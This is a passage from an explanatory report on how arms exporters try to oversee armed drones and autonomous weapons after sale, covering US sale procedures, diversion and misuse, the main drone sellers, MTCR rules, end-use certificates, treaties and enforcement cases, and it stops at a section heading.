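# Keeping oversight of autonomous weapons and drones after they are sold abroad

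## What does it mean to oversee a weapon after it has been sold abroad?

End-use control is an exporting government's attempt to limit what happens to weapons after delivery. Every major arms exporter attempts it in some form. *End-Use Controls* (Bromley, 2015) defines it as the attempt to restrict "how, where, and by whom" a buyer uses exported goods. This is difficult because the weapon now belongs to someone else, is in another country and may stay in service for decades. Armed drones have brought many new buyers and sellers into the arms trade. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, create additional problems.

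### One sale, from request to disposal

The United States accounted for 42 per cent of world exports of major arms in 2021–25, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). Bromley judged US end-use controls to be the most wide-ranging of any state's. An American sale is therefore a useful example, though most other exporters have less extensive controls.

A foreign government can buy American weapons in two ways. In one, a Foreign Military Sale, the US government is the seller. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) describes the steps. The buyer consults US officials and sends a letter of request. Pentagon staff check the request, and other officials consider whether the United States can release the technology. The State Department then approves or refuses the sale. If the sale meets certain criteria, the administration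 must also notify Congress, and the Pentagon holds back its offer until the review period ends. The offer, called a Letter of Offer and Acceptance, takes effect as the contract when the buyer signs it and pays a deposit.

The other way is a direct commercial sale, in which the buyer deals with a company that needs an export licence from the State Department. The department authorised $226.8 billion in commercial sales in fiscal year 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), though authorised sales may not yet have been delivered. US law sets conditions on use and onward transfer for both routes.

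Manufacture and shipping usually take up most of the time. Ownership normally passes to the buyer during this phase, before the weapon leaves the United States. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon body that runs government sales, publishes the terms that go into every such contract. Under its *Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions*, title normally passes at the first point of shipment, which is the manufacturer's loading facility for new equipment and an American depot for equipment from US stocks. The US government remains responsible for guarding the weapon until the buyer's representative takes control of the shipment, according to another edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*.

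Until delivery, the United States can cancel or suspend the sale in unusual and compelling circumstances, if it bears its suppliers' termination costs. The standard terms give it no similar right to take the weapon back after delivery. It still has influence through the contract, in which the buyer promises to use the weapon only for listed purposes, to ask before passing it on and to admit inspectors. It also has practical influence, because an air force that flies American aircraft relies on the United States for spare parts, repairs and training, and will probably want to buy from it again.

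The United States applies enhanced end-use monitoring to its more sensitive exports, a stricter regime than the routine checks on other equipment. DSCA's policy memorandum *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (May 2026) generally forbids transferring these weapons to a storage site that American inspectors have not certified, and requires inventories by serial number. American officials do not routinely see what happens once the buyer's forces take a weapon out of storage and use it, but they have a contractual right to verify reports of unauthorised use.

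The paperwork for a sale may close long before the buyer fires the weapon, scraps it or asks to transfer it to someone else, because closure depends only on completing deliveries and services. The buyer's promises seem to remain in force after closure. The 2026 memorandum provides for removing enhanced-monitoring terms from closed cases when DSCA downgrades a weapon, which would be pointless if closure had already ended those terms. In 2007 DSCA told staff to keep records of closely monitored items until final disposal. It also identified shipping, use, storage and disposal as the phases most vulnerable to unauthorised transfer.

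### Who holds it, where it goes and how it is used

An exporter may want to know or control three things about a weapon in the years after it is sold. The first is who holds it, whether that is the end user (the force or agency named in the sale) or somebody else. The second is where it goes, since the end user can keep a weapon but take it to a province or across a border where the exporter did not want it. The third is how the holder uses it, including against which targets and under what rules. Each requires different evidence. An official can check who holds the weapons by counting them, and a visit or a tracking device can establish where they are, but to judge how they are used, somebody has to find out what happened in particular attacks.

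Oversight can fail in two distinct ways. The first is diversion, in which equipment reaches a holder the exporter did not authorise, whether by resale, gift, theft or capture. Sweden sold AT-4 anti-tank weapons to Venezuela in the mid-1980s. Bromley recounts that in 2009 the weapons, by then more than twenty years old, turned up with the FARC, a Colombian rebel army. Sweden's licensing authority opened an investigation, suspended exports to Venezuela and found Venezuela's answers unsatisfactory.

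Misuse occurs when the authorised holder uses a weapon for a purpose that the terms of sale or the law forbid. Indonesia had agreed with Britain that its military would not use British-supplied equipment in Aceh, a province with a separatist rebellion. Bromley cites reports from 2003 that the army had sent British-made Scorpion tanks there. The British government maintained that Indonesia had not broken the agreement, so the misuse remains alleged. The tanks had not changed hands, so an inspector with a list of serial numbers could have found every one in the Indonesian army's possession and reported no problem.

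Official documents often use "diversion" both for weapons reaching unauthorised users and for weapons being put to unauthorised uses. The buyer in a US government sale agrees not to "divert" equipment to purposes other than the stated one, and Domit, Stohl and colleagues (2025), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, likewise include both unauthorised users and unauthorised uses. This broad sense is convenient for drafting treaties but less helpful for judging whether a control works, because a measure that prevents theft from a depot may do nothing to stop an army from bombing the wrong people.

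Exporters can oversee a weapon after its sale through promises, inspections and technical locks. The buyer signs the promises, often in an end-use certificate, which names the end user and limits use and retransfer (when the first recipient passes the equipment on). Inspections take place after delivery, when the exporter's officials compare what the buyer holds with what the seller shipped. Technical locks are hardware or software features that stop a weapon working outside set conditions, for example after a certain date or beyond a certain area.

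### What makes a weapon autonomous

A weapon is usually considered autonomous if it selects its own targets. Sari (2026) compares the definition in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons with others, including the one under discussion at the United Nations, and finds that they all include selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* also treats selection as the core of the definition. Selection distinguishes autonomous weapons from software that only advises a human and from weapons that carry force to a target a person chose in advance, such as a cruise missile that flies itself to a particular bridge.

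A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, even if it takes off and navigates by itself, because a person watches its camera feed and decides on each strike.

Loitering munitions are harder to classify. They are drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves by striking a target. Many now carry automatic target recognition, software that compares camera images with learned patterns of objects such as tanks or radars. A person selects the target if the software marks a likely tank and an operator decides whether to attack it, but the machine selects the target if the munition may attack whatever matches the pattern. The same munition can operate either way on different days, and the difference may be one setting.

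A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked on a description of these systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) later considered the description in the group's draft report workable and urged states not to weaken it. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

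Shortly before the adoption, the chair made two clarifications, recorded in a United Nations machine transcript. The first was that the description concerns what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. On this reading, a seller cannot take a munition out of the category by supplying it with the autonomous mode switched off if the mode can still be switched on. The second clarification distinguished two ways of telling a weapon what to attack. A crew may pick out a specific group of targets, such as one formation, or it may give the weapon a class of targets and let the machine choose within that class. A weapon used in the second way still falls under the description. An example would be a munition set to find and hit any tank in a valley.

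None of this yet binds an exporter. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that states agreed in November 2026 to open a path towards an international agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were among the reluctant states. SIPRI notes that no dedicated binding instrument covers armed drones either.

### What changes for the exporter

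A weapon that selects its own targets can work without a radio link. This is a large part of its military appeal, because armies now jam radio signals heavily. It also means that the operator and the seller may have no way to monitor the weapon or call it off after launch.

A weapon's behaviour can also change with new software. An inspector who checks serial numbers can confirm the identity of the airframes but not what they will now attack. Learning that would require examining or testing the software, which governments guard. At the September session Turkey, a large exporter of drones, stated for the record that nothing in the text should require sharing source code or training data. The seller does have some leverage over a buyer that depends on it for updates, at least until the buyer learns to write its own.

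A large piloted drone also needs pilots, sensor operators and mechanics, and if the seller trains them, its staff get to know the buyer's units and bases. A munition that finds its own target needs fewer trained people, so the seller has less reason to be present, and a militia that acquires such munitions has less to learn.

Finally, many types are cheap and can be used only once. SIPRI describes one-way attack drones as increasingly similar to short-range missiles and counts the affordability of armed drones among the things changing warfare. An exploded munition leaves little to count, so if a depot is fifty short, the exporter has to work out whether the army fired them or somebody sold them. A single-use weapon also doesn't need two decades of spare parts, so its supplier lacks much of the practical influence that a supplier of aircraft has. Remotely piloted one-way drones present the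 same difficulty, so this is a problem with expendable weapons in general.

Most of the evidence on how well oversight works concerns piloted drones and ordinary arms such as missiles, rifles and helicopters. SIPRI lists autonomous weapons among the systems in routine use in the armed conflicts of 2025, but there is little public information about who has bought them and on what terms. Even for military drones as a whole, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems* calls it almost impossible to track buyers from unclassified sources. It estimates roughly that in the early 2020s more than 100 countries had military drones of some kind and around 40 had armed ones.

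The record of ordinary arms should be a fairly good guide to the custody and location of newer weapons, because a corrupt quartermaster, a forged certificate or a government that quietly supplies its ally can defeat controls whatever software the weapon runs. It is a weaker guide to how those weapons are used. Experience with piloted drones probably makes overseeing use look easier than it is for autonomous weapons, because a human crew, a data link and recorded video leave investigators more evidence than a munition that chose its own target and blew up.

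### An invented sale

Suppose a government sells 1,000 loitering munitions with onboard target recognition and 20 control stations to a friendly state. A neighboring country is at war, and the buyer favors one side. Crews use a control station to plan the flight, tell the software which classes of object to look for, and launch the munition. The munition can then wait for the crew to confirm a target or, in another mode, attack by itself inside an area the crew has marked. On the UN chair's reading, having that second mode makes it an autonomous weapon, even if the buyer promises never to use the mode.

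The buyer signs the usual undertakings, and the seller's inspectors approve its depots. A year later the inspectors return and count 700 of the 1,000 munitions and all 20 stations. The army's log lists the missing 300 as fired in training and in border skirmishes. The log may be accurate. Alternatively, a hundred of the munitions may have been trucked across the border, which would be diversion. Or the army may have fired all 300 and hit a market town with some of them, which could be misuse even though the log is accurate. The inspectors would get the same count in each case. The stations are easier to track than the munitions because there are only 20 of them and launching a munition doesn't use them up.

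## Who sells armed drones and autonomous weapons, and does a strict seller lose the sale?

Five countries supply most of the military drones sold abroad: the United States, Israel, China, Turkey and Iran. They attach very different conditions to their sales, so a buyer that dislikes one government's terms can try another. American officials and analysts have therefore argued for selling more freely, saying that a refusal only sends the buyer to a less careful seller. Sales records give that argument some support, but they are incomplete and contain almost nothing about autonomous weapons as such.

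### The five main sellers

SIPRI's Arms Transfers Database lists 294 deals for military drones between 2001 and 2023, counting each deal once however many aircraft it includes. Israel made 101 of the deals, the United States 82, Turkey 42, China 39 and Iran 11. The total includes unarmed surveillance drones but leaves out loitering munitions.

The order is different for armed drones. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) puts Turkey's share of the whole military drone market at 65 per cent, but this is probably the CNAS figure, which covers only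 armed drones and only three sellers.

SIPRI's newest drone figures, for 2022–25, give a third ranking, in which the United States and Iran together account for 86 per cent of world exports. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*, and Dimitratos (2026), on the Greek defence site Onalert, both report the figure. All other exporters, including Turkey, China and Israel, share the remaining 14 per cent. This is probably because SIPRI counted individual drones, and Ukraine and Russia received cheap ones in bulk. China delivered only 220 drones to 16 countries in the decade to about 2021, according to SIPRI figures in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*, and one shipment of small one-way drones could exceed that total.

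The customer lists are more useful for oversight than the rankings. Nearly half of the American deals up to 2023 were with NATO allies. Israel had the most customers, at 39 countries. Turkey has sold widely in Africa. CNAS found that drone transfers there averaged two a year before 2020 and nearly 13 a year afterwards, and many were of Turkey's armed Bayraktar TB2. China's customers have included Turkmenistan and American partners such as Iraq, Egypt and Saudi Arabia (The Wire China, *The Drone Dealer*, 2021). Iran has few state customers, but it has armed Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

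A country at war can often find several suppliers at once. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) found that Sudan's armed forces received armed drones, armoured vehicles and transport aircraft from at least five states: Belarus, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). If one had insisted on strict conditions, the armed forces could have asked the other four.

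Loitering munitions have a somewhat different set of sellers. They date from the late 1980s, but according to CNAS they drew little international interest until Azerbaijan used them successfully against Armenia in 2020. The United States and Poland have since sent large numbers to Ukraine (the American Switchblade and the Polish Warmate), and Iran has exported its Shahed and Ababil types to Russia, Tajikistan and armed groups.

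### What the records leave out

SIPRI compiles its database entirely from published material, such as trade magazines, newspapers, company reports, parliamentary papers and governments' own export reports. *Sources and methods* explains that researchers add a deal once they have reliable information that a buyer has placed an order or deliveries have begun. The sources often give different numbers and dates, so many entries are cautious estimates. Deals that both governments keep quiet may never appear. Secrecy is a problem even with the United States. George and colleagues report that American secrecy about arms for Ukraine increased notably in 2025, which made reliable estimates difficult.

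The database also leaves out many weapons and transfers by design. It excludes drones that weigh less than 150 kilograms when loaded, including most of the small quadcopters that armies now use to drop grenades. It classes loitering munitions and other one-way attack drones as missiles, so they don't appear under aircraft. It covers some engines and long-range sensors but omits most other components, along with repairs, support and transfers of technology. It counts production under licence, so a Turkish drone built in the buyer's own factory should appear if the licence is public, but a drone that the buyer designs around imported motors and circuit boards will not. It counts only weapons that the supplier handed over voluntarily and with its government's authorisation, which excludes captured drones and most illicit onward trade.

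The other main record is the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, which relies on reports from governments. The General Assembly created it in 1991 and asks every member state to report its arms imports and exports by 31 May each year. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), 175 states have reported at least once, and the Register captures an estimated 90 per cent of the volume of the world arms trade because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. That estimate covers all arms, so the Register could still miss a large part of the drone trade. Drones are a small part of the total, and some of the busiest drone sellers are minor exporters of other weapons. Iran, for example, made 0.3 per cent of major arms exports in 2021–25.

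In 2016 a United Nations expert group recommended adding armed drones by name to the Register's category for combat aircraft. UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* gives the current wording, which covers fixed-wing drones that attack with missiles, bombs, guns or other weapons, and a similar class of uncrewed helicopters. A loitering munition is hard to classify under this wording because it carries no separate weapon and hits the target itself. One government might report it as an aircraft, another as a missile and a third not at all.

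Neither record has a category for autonomy. If a state exported 1,000 loitering munitions and 20 control stations, and the press reported the sale, SIPRI would probably enter 1,000 missiles and leave out the stations as support equipment. If the seller later sent a software update that let the munitions choose their own targets, the entry would not change, even though the buyer would now have an autonomous weapon. Nobody can therefore reliably rank autonomous weapon exporters from public data. The best available substitute is a list of who sells loitering munitions, though only some of these munitions can select targets.

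### The presumption of denial

For most of the time that China and Turkey were building up their sales, the United States rarely exported large armed drones. The main legal reason was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement that the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its 35 current partners apply common guidelines through their own laws.

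The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes the regime's rules for drone exports. Category I includes any complete drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Partner governments should apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these drones, whatever their intended use, and may approve them only rarely. Governments have much more freedom to export drones in Category II, which includes other drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres.

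The presumption is a default, so the exporting government can still approve a Category I sale. If it does, the guidelines require it to obtain a binding promise from the buyer's government not to pass on the drones, or copies of them, without consent. The exporting government must also take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses the drones only for the stated purpose, so its responsibility continues after the sale.

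The thresholds suit missiles better than drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a November 2020 article by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, points out that in 1987 drones mostly flew one-way missions to test missile accuracy or watched the enemy at very short range. A modern armed drone can stay up for a day and return. The presumption also depends on size, so it never applied to Turkey's TB2, whose payload is far below 500 kilograms, or to most loitering munitions. Although Turkey belongs to the MTCR, it could still sell the TB2 freely.

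China is not a partner, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. It maintains that the drones it exports fall just short of Category I, but press and expert reports that the Congressional Research Service cites name China as an exporter of Category I drones.

### What refused buyers did next

The best-known evidence that buyers refused by one seller turn to another comes from the Middle East. Horowitz and colleagues report that Jordan, Iraq, the UAE and Saudi Arabia all bought Chinese armed drones after the United States turned down their requests for American ones. Justin Bronk, a researcher interviewed by The Wire China, said that countries seeking armed drones at that time "only had one choice: China".

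Figures on the spread of armed drones fit this account. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had them before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of those bought from China, and one, France, bought from the United States. Nine of China's 11 customers were not democracies when they first acquired the drones.

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) tested statistically whether security threats, a desire for status and type of government predicted which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Type of government made no significant difference up to 2010. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. The study attributes the change to China's arrival as an exporter, which made armed drones easier to obtain, mainly for non-democracies. States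 that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones, so some of the demand had little to do with military threats.

The effect seems to be large. ThePrint, citing the paper, reports that non-democracies were over four times more likely than democracies to pursue armed drones after China entered the market. In their 2020 article, Horowitz and colleagues put the ratio for acquiring them at more than eight to one. If the two figures are comparable, the bigger gap in acquisition suggests that non-democracies were also better able to get the drones they sought, as one would expect if a new supplier had become willing to sell to them.

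This is good evidence that supply mattered, but weaker evidence that American refusals sent buyers to China. Other things changed around 2011 besides Chinese exports, including the start of several wars in the Arab world, and these may have raised demand, especially among non-democracies. The study also compares what countries sought and obtained, which does not show what a particular buyer would have done if the United States had approved the sale. Some of China's customers may never have asked the United States, and some might have bought from both.

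### Looser American rules

The United States has since changed its policy in ways that provide a rough test. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it spent two years trying and failing to persuade the other MTCR partners to relax the guidelines, then acted alone in July 2020. The first Trump administration announced that it would treat a subset of Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. This removed the presumption of denial for aircraft such as the Predator and Reaper. The Biden administration kept the policy.

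The administration notified Congress of armed drone sales to Taiwan and the UAE within months. But CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones up to September 2023, and in September 2025 Al-Monitor (2025) still listed the UAE among countries that had struggled to acquire the best American models. This suggests that the presumption was not the main obstacle, and that political reluctance, technology security and slow procedures, as well as the MTCR, were holding up sales. The evidence is not conclusive, because three years is a short time to negotiate and deliver a large drone.

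The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department said it would review drone requests case by case, much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. An unnamed official told Reuters that the policy would put the United States ahead of Turkey and China as a supplier of drones (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The change opened the way for a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. Washington and Beijing both issued further rules on drone exports in 2026.

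In 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that relaxing the export rules for large drones could make it easier to justify doing the same for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, which the rules put in the same category.

### Is a sale with conditions better than no sale?

Supporters of selling argue that an exporter has no say over a drone it did not supply, whereas a buyer makes promises to the seller and depends on it for parts and ammunition. Horowitz and colleagues note that even France once needed American permission to deploy its armed Reapers. CNAS (2017) recommended considering sales of armed drones to close partners that accepted principles for their proper use. Dent and Rumley (2025), in *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, welcome the looser policy for similar reasons, but they also want strict nonproliferation terms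 and a robust oversight mechanism. They say that competing with China for sales is not a strategy in itself.

A drone sale may also lead to other business. *Diplomatic Drones?*, a 2026 article by Michael Boyle and Wojtek Wolfe, argues that exporters use drones to deepen a relationship through follow-on sales and cooperation agreements, according to a summary in India's World. If so, a seller that refuses may lose years of influence as well as the contract. However, a follow-on deal shows that the seller was trying to gain influence, not that the buyer changed its behaviour, and a buyer with several suppliers may not need to.

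The opposing argument is that competition gradually weakens the conditions sellers impose. If buyers can get a similar drone with fewer questions, a strict seller has to relax its terms or lose the order. Chinese terms are comparatively light. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, has described China's refusal to "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies" as an advantage. Tank and colleagues describe Turkey's export conditions as lax too, and say this raises humanitarian risks. The American changes of 2020 and 2025 are some evidence for the argument, because the government openly justified the second as a response to Turkish and Chinese competition. So far, though, the changes mainly concern who may buy, and the statutory limits on use and retransfer still apply to every buyer. Competition has clearly affected the decision to sell, but it is harder to tell whether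 it has also weakened the promises that buyers sign.

Refusing a sale may achieve something even when the buyer goes elsewhere, since the substitute can be worse or arrive later. Saudi Arabia bought Chinese drones after the American refusal, but in 2025 it still wanted more than 100 Reapers, so the Chinese aircraft evidently hadn't met its needs. The refusal had kept a capability from Saudi Arabia for some years. But the case also weakens the argument for selling, because American conditions would govern only the Reapers, and the Saudi air force could still use its Chinese drones for any mission that Washington would not allow.

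Sellers also refuse sales for reasons unrelated to competition. Kuramitsu cites a Reuters report that the United States had held back large drones from Ukraine for fear that advanced technology would fall into enemy hands. The refusal would still serve that purpose if Ukraine bought Chinese or Turkish drones instead.

Public data show that refused buyers often found another supplier, and roughly when. Governments seldom publish refusals, so the data can't be used to count how many requests Washington turned down or how many countries gave up after being refused. The data also don't cover how buyers used the drones, so they can't establish whether American conditions led to better conduct than Chinese ones. Testing that would require comparing similar countries that bought from different sellers and investigating their strikes.

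The argument that refusing a sale is futile is probably strongest for loitering munitions. If the United States refuses to sell a Reaper, it can expect the buyer to find the alternatives noticeably worse. Small one-way drones are cheaper, more countries make them, and the presumption of denial does not apply to most of them. A strict seller might still have an advantage if its target recognition software were much better than its rivals', but buyers who mainly need large numbers may well accept a worse product.

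## What conditions can an exporter attach to a sale, and how are they enforced?

A government that sells a weapon abroad can limit what the buyer does with it. Exporters draw on much the same six conditions, although few ask for all of them. The buyer may have to name the end user, use the weapon only for listed purposes, get the exporter's consent before passing it on, store it securely, admit inspectors and agree not to modify it. These conditions are harder to enforce than to write, because the buyer usually has the weapon by the time it breaks one.

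### What the buyer signs

When the end user is a state body, an official of the buyer's government normally signs an end-use certificate. A private buyer signs an end-use statement, which its government is supposed to certify. Domit and colleagues point out that governments sometimes don't certify these statements, which leaves the exporting state with only the buyer's assurance.

A certificate is of little use unless it identifies exactly who will hold the weapon. Handing a drone to the interior ministry's police breaks the promise if the certificate names the air force as the end user, but not if it names only the government. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons found in war zones, examined 75 end-use documents in 2019. Some gave the end user only as "government", and nearly half of the certificates had no unique reference number. All 75 documents came from cases in which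 the arms were later diverted, so they probably make certificates look worse than they generally are.

The permitted purpose can be as broad as national defence or as narrow as training. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* gives the example of an army that receives arms for training only but then uses them in security operations. Such a breach is obvious under a narrow clause, but a buyer limited only to national defence can argue that almost any operation qualifies.

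Some retransfer clauses forbid any onward transfer. Others require the exporter's written consent for each transfer, and still others allow only transfers the exporter approved when the buyer signed. Nearly all of the 75 documents contained a retransfer clause, but in 19 different wordings.

Switzerland once lost control of a shipment of hand grenades because its ban on re-export was loosely worded. In 2003 it exported more than 225,000 grenades to a Middle Eastern country, which signed a declaration promising not to re-export them. The next year the buyer gave some to another government in the region, which lost them, and in 2021 investigators found a Swiss-made grenade in Syria's Aleppo province. The buyer's signed declaration did not define re-export or distinguish it from a gift. Switzerland still regarded the gift as diversion, and in 2012 it rewrote the declaration to cover transfers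 without payment.

Storage clauses require the buyer to guard the weapon to an agreed standard. They probably matter more for loitering munitions, which a thief can load onto a truck, than for large drones that need a runway.

An exporter has no general right to enter another country's bases, so it needs the buyer to agree to a written inspection clause. International guidelines treat this clause as optional, though Domit and colleagues find that more exporters now ask for it. Switzerland requires it for riskier destinations, also as a result of the grenade case.

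Some exporters also forbid modification. The MTCR guidelines, for instance, call for a promise not to modify or copy certain missile and drone technology without consent. It is unclear how such a clause applies to a weapon that runs on software. If the buyer in the invented sale updated its munitions' software to recognise a new class of vehicle, the airframes would stay the same, and a clause written for hardware might not cover the change.

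### Who has to keep the promise?

The same condition can bind different parties, depending on the route of the sale. The table gives the usual position under American rules.

| Condition | Government-to-government sale | Commercial sale | Dual-use export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named end user | Buyer's government | Exporter, under its licence, and the buyer | Exporter, which must screen its customer |
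| Permitted purposes | Buyer's government | Buyer, and the exporter if it knows of a breach | Exporter, mainly through bans on certain military uses |
| No retransfer without consent | Buyer's government | Any foreign holder | Any foreign holder, if the new destination needs a licence |
| Secure storage | Buyer's government | Buyer | Usually nobody |
| Inspection | Buyer's government | Buyer | Buyer, if it agreed to checks |
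| No modification | Buyer's government, if the contract has the clause | Buyer, if the licence or certificate has the clause | Usually nobody |

In a government-to-government sale, the buying government makes its promises directly to the selling government. American officials know whom to confront about a breach, but no court can compel a foreign government to comply.

In a commercial sale, the American exporter must carry out any conditions the State Department attaches to the licence and keep records for five years after it expires, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department can amend, suspend or revoke the licence, but revoking it has no effect on weapons the buyer already holds. A licence also lasts only four years, or until the company has delivered everything it covers. The foreign buyer must observe the terms too, and US embassy staff check on some buyers under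 a programme called Blue Lantern. If a buyer breaks the terms, American prosecutors can pursue the exporter far more easily than they can pursue a foreign army, so the legal threat falls mainly on the exporter, which has the least control over the weapon after delivery.

The Commerce Department regulates most dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and include many commercial drones and drone parts. Its rules still apply once the goods are abroad, so a foreign customer may need American permission to re-export them, but the customer's government doesn't routinely promise anything. The law firm Wilson Sonsini told drone companies in August 2026 that end-use certificates might now be advisable in many situations. Such a certificate mainly helps the exporter show that it asked the right questions.

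### American limits on use and retransfer

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 is the legal basis for American conditions on military equipment. Under section 3, the United States may sell equipment to a country only if that country agrees not to transfer it without the president's consent, to use it only for the purposes for which the United States supplied it, and to protect it about as well as the United States would. The president may not consent to a transfer that the United States would not make itself.

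Section 4 allows the United States to sell arms only for internal security, legitimate self-defence, preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, taking part in regional or United Nations collective security measures, and public works by the armed forces of less developed countries. These purposes are broad. Internal security could include a drone strike on an insurgent camp, Congress did not define legitimate self-defence, and nearly every government describes its own wars as defensive. The list also does not distinguish between ways of choosing targets, so a buyer that switched on a munition's autonomous mode in a defensive war would probably be within section 4, although the laws of war would still apply to the attack.

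The heaviest penalty, also in Section 3, is ineligibility for further sales. The president must report to Congress on learning that a buyer may have committed a substantial violation. The country becomes ineligible if the president formally determines, or Congress decides by joint resolution, that it has committed one. Ineligibility can also stop deliveries under earlier sales. It lasts until the president finds that the violation has ended and the country gives satisfactory assurances that it will not happen again.

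The president can avoid this by declining to make the formal determination, since the law lets him judge whether a violation is substantial. He can also make the determination but let cash sales and deliveries under earlier sales continue, by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security. Congress can overrule that certification only by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

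### The Arms Trade Treaty and the European Union

Many other exporters work under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which deals mainly with the decision to sell. A government may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, Article 7 requires it to assess whether the buyer could use the arms to seriously violate humanitarian or human rights law, and to consider measures to lower the risk. It must refuse if an overriding risk remains.

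Article 11 requires the exporter to assess the risk of diversion beforehand and allows it to ask for extra documents or assurances. Importing states have to help by supplying information. At least 61 of the 70 states whose initial reports on the treaty are public mention using end-use documents, most often to judge risk or as part of a licence application. Project Ploughshares argues that the treaty treats diversion to an unauthorised use as seriously as diversion to an unauthorised user. On that reading, an exporter must check how its weapons are used as well as who holds them.

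The treaty has much less effect after delivery. It encourages an exporter to reassess an authorisation if relevant new information emerges, and it obliges a state that detects diversion to take appropriate measures, but it sets no penalty for a buyer that breaks its commitments. It also does not cover most of the drone trade, because only China, of the five main sellers of military drones, is a party. Israel and Turkey have signed but not ratified it, the United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not join, and Iran has not signed. More generally, SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that key suppliers and recipients remain outside the treaty and that many members do not submit their reports.

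The European Union has more detailed rules on certificates. Its common position on arms exports binds the member states, although each still issues its own licences. Article 5, as amended in April 2025, permits a licence only on the basis of "reliable prior knowledge of end use" in the destination country. This generally means a thoroughly checked certificate or some other official authorisation. Member states may, but need not, also require the end user to accept specific verification mechanisms, so one member can insist on inspections while another accepts a signed certificate alone for a similar drone.

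SIPRI notes that the 2025 amendments strengthened the language on risk assessment and aimed to make joint production and arms transfers to Ukraine easier. These aims can conflict. If companies in four countries build a drone together, each government may want a veto over where it goes, but the project runs more smoothly if some give theirs up. SIPRI reports that some member states resisted related proposals on transfers within the EU because they feared losing national oversight.

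### When a buyer breaks its word

An exporter that suspects a breach usually starts by asking for an explanation, as Sweden did when its anti-tank weapons were found in Colombia. It can then protest formally, refuse the next licence, withhold spare parts, suspend deliveries, or eventually stop selling to the buyer.

Governments usually restrict some exports rather than impose a full embargo. In September 2024, Britain suspended exports that the Israeli armed forces might use in a breach of humanitarian law, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The United States stopped supplying Israel with cluster munitions in 1982, after Israel used them in Lebanon, and lifted the ban six years later. It kept selling Israel other weapons during the ban.

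The heaviest penalty is rare partly because it also hurts the exporter. Its factories lose orders, and its government loses the influence that comes with training and spare parts. The buyer is often an ally whose bases or intelligence the exporter needs. If the buyer can turn to other suppliers, the exporter may take these losses and achieve very little. Violations are also hard to prove, especially of clauses on how the weapons may be used, because the buyer usually controls the evidence of what happened in an attack.

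A small exporter has even less power over an important customer. United Nations investigators traced helicopters in Libya to the UAE, which had received four from Belarus in 2014 and seven from Czechia in 2015. Belarus told the investigators that the UAE had not asked permission to pass on the Belarusian helicopter, and the Czech licence contained a clause against retransfer. Neither case shut the UAE out of the arms market, and by 2020 the United States was ready to sell it armed drones.

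The United States has also broken a promise to an exporter. In December 2015 Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile under a certificate that named the United States as the end user. Ten weeks later investigators found its launch tube in Ramadi, Iraq. Conflict Armament Research concluded that the United States, Saudi Arabia and others had passed on imported weapons without the exporters' permission, apparently to Syrian opposition forces, and that Islamic State then obtained some of them. Bulgaria could hardly have barred the United States from further sales, because it relies on the United States for its defence through NATO.

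### Switzerland's refusal to Germany

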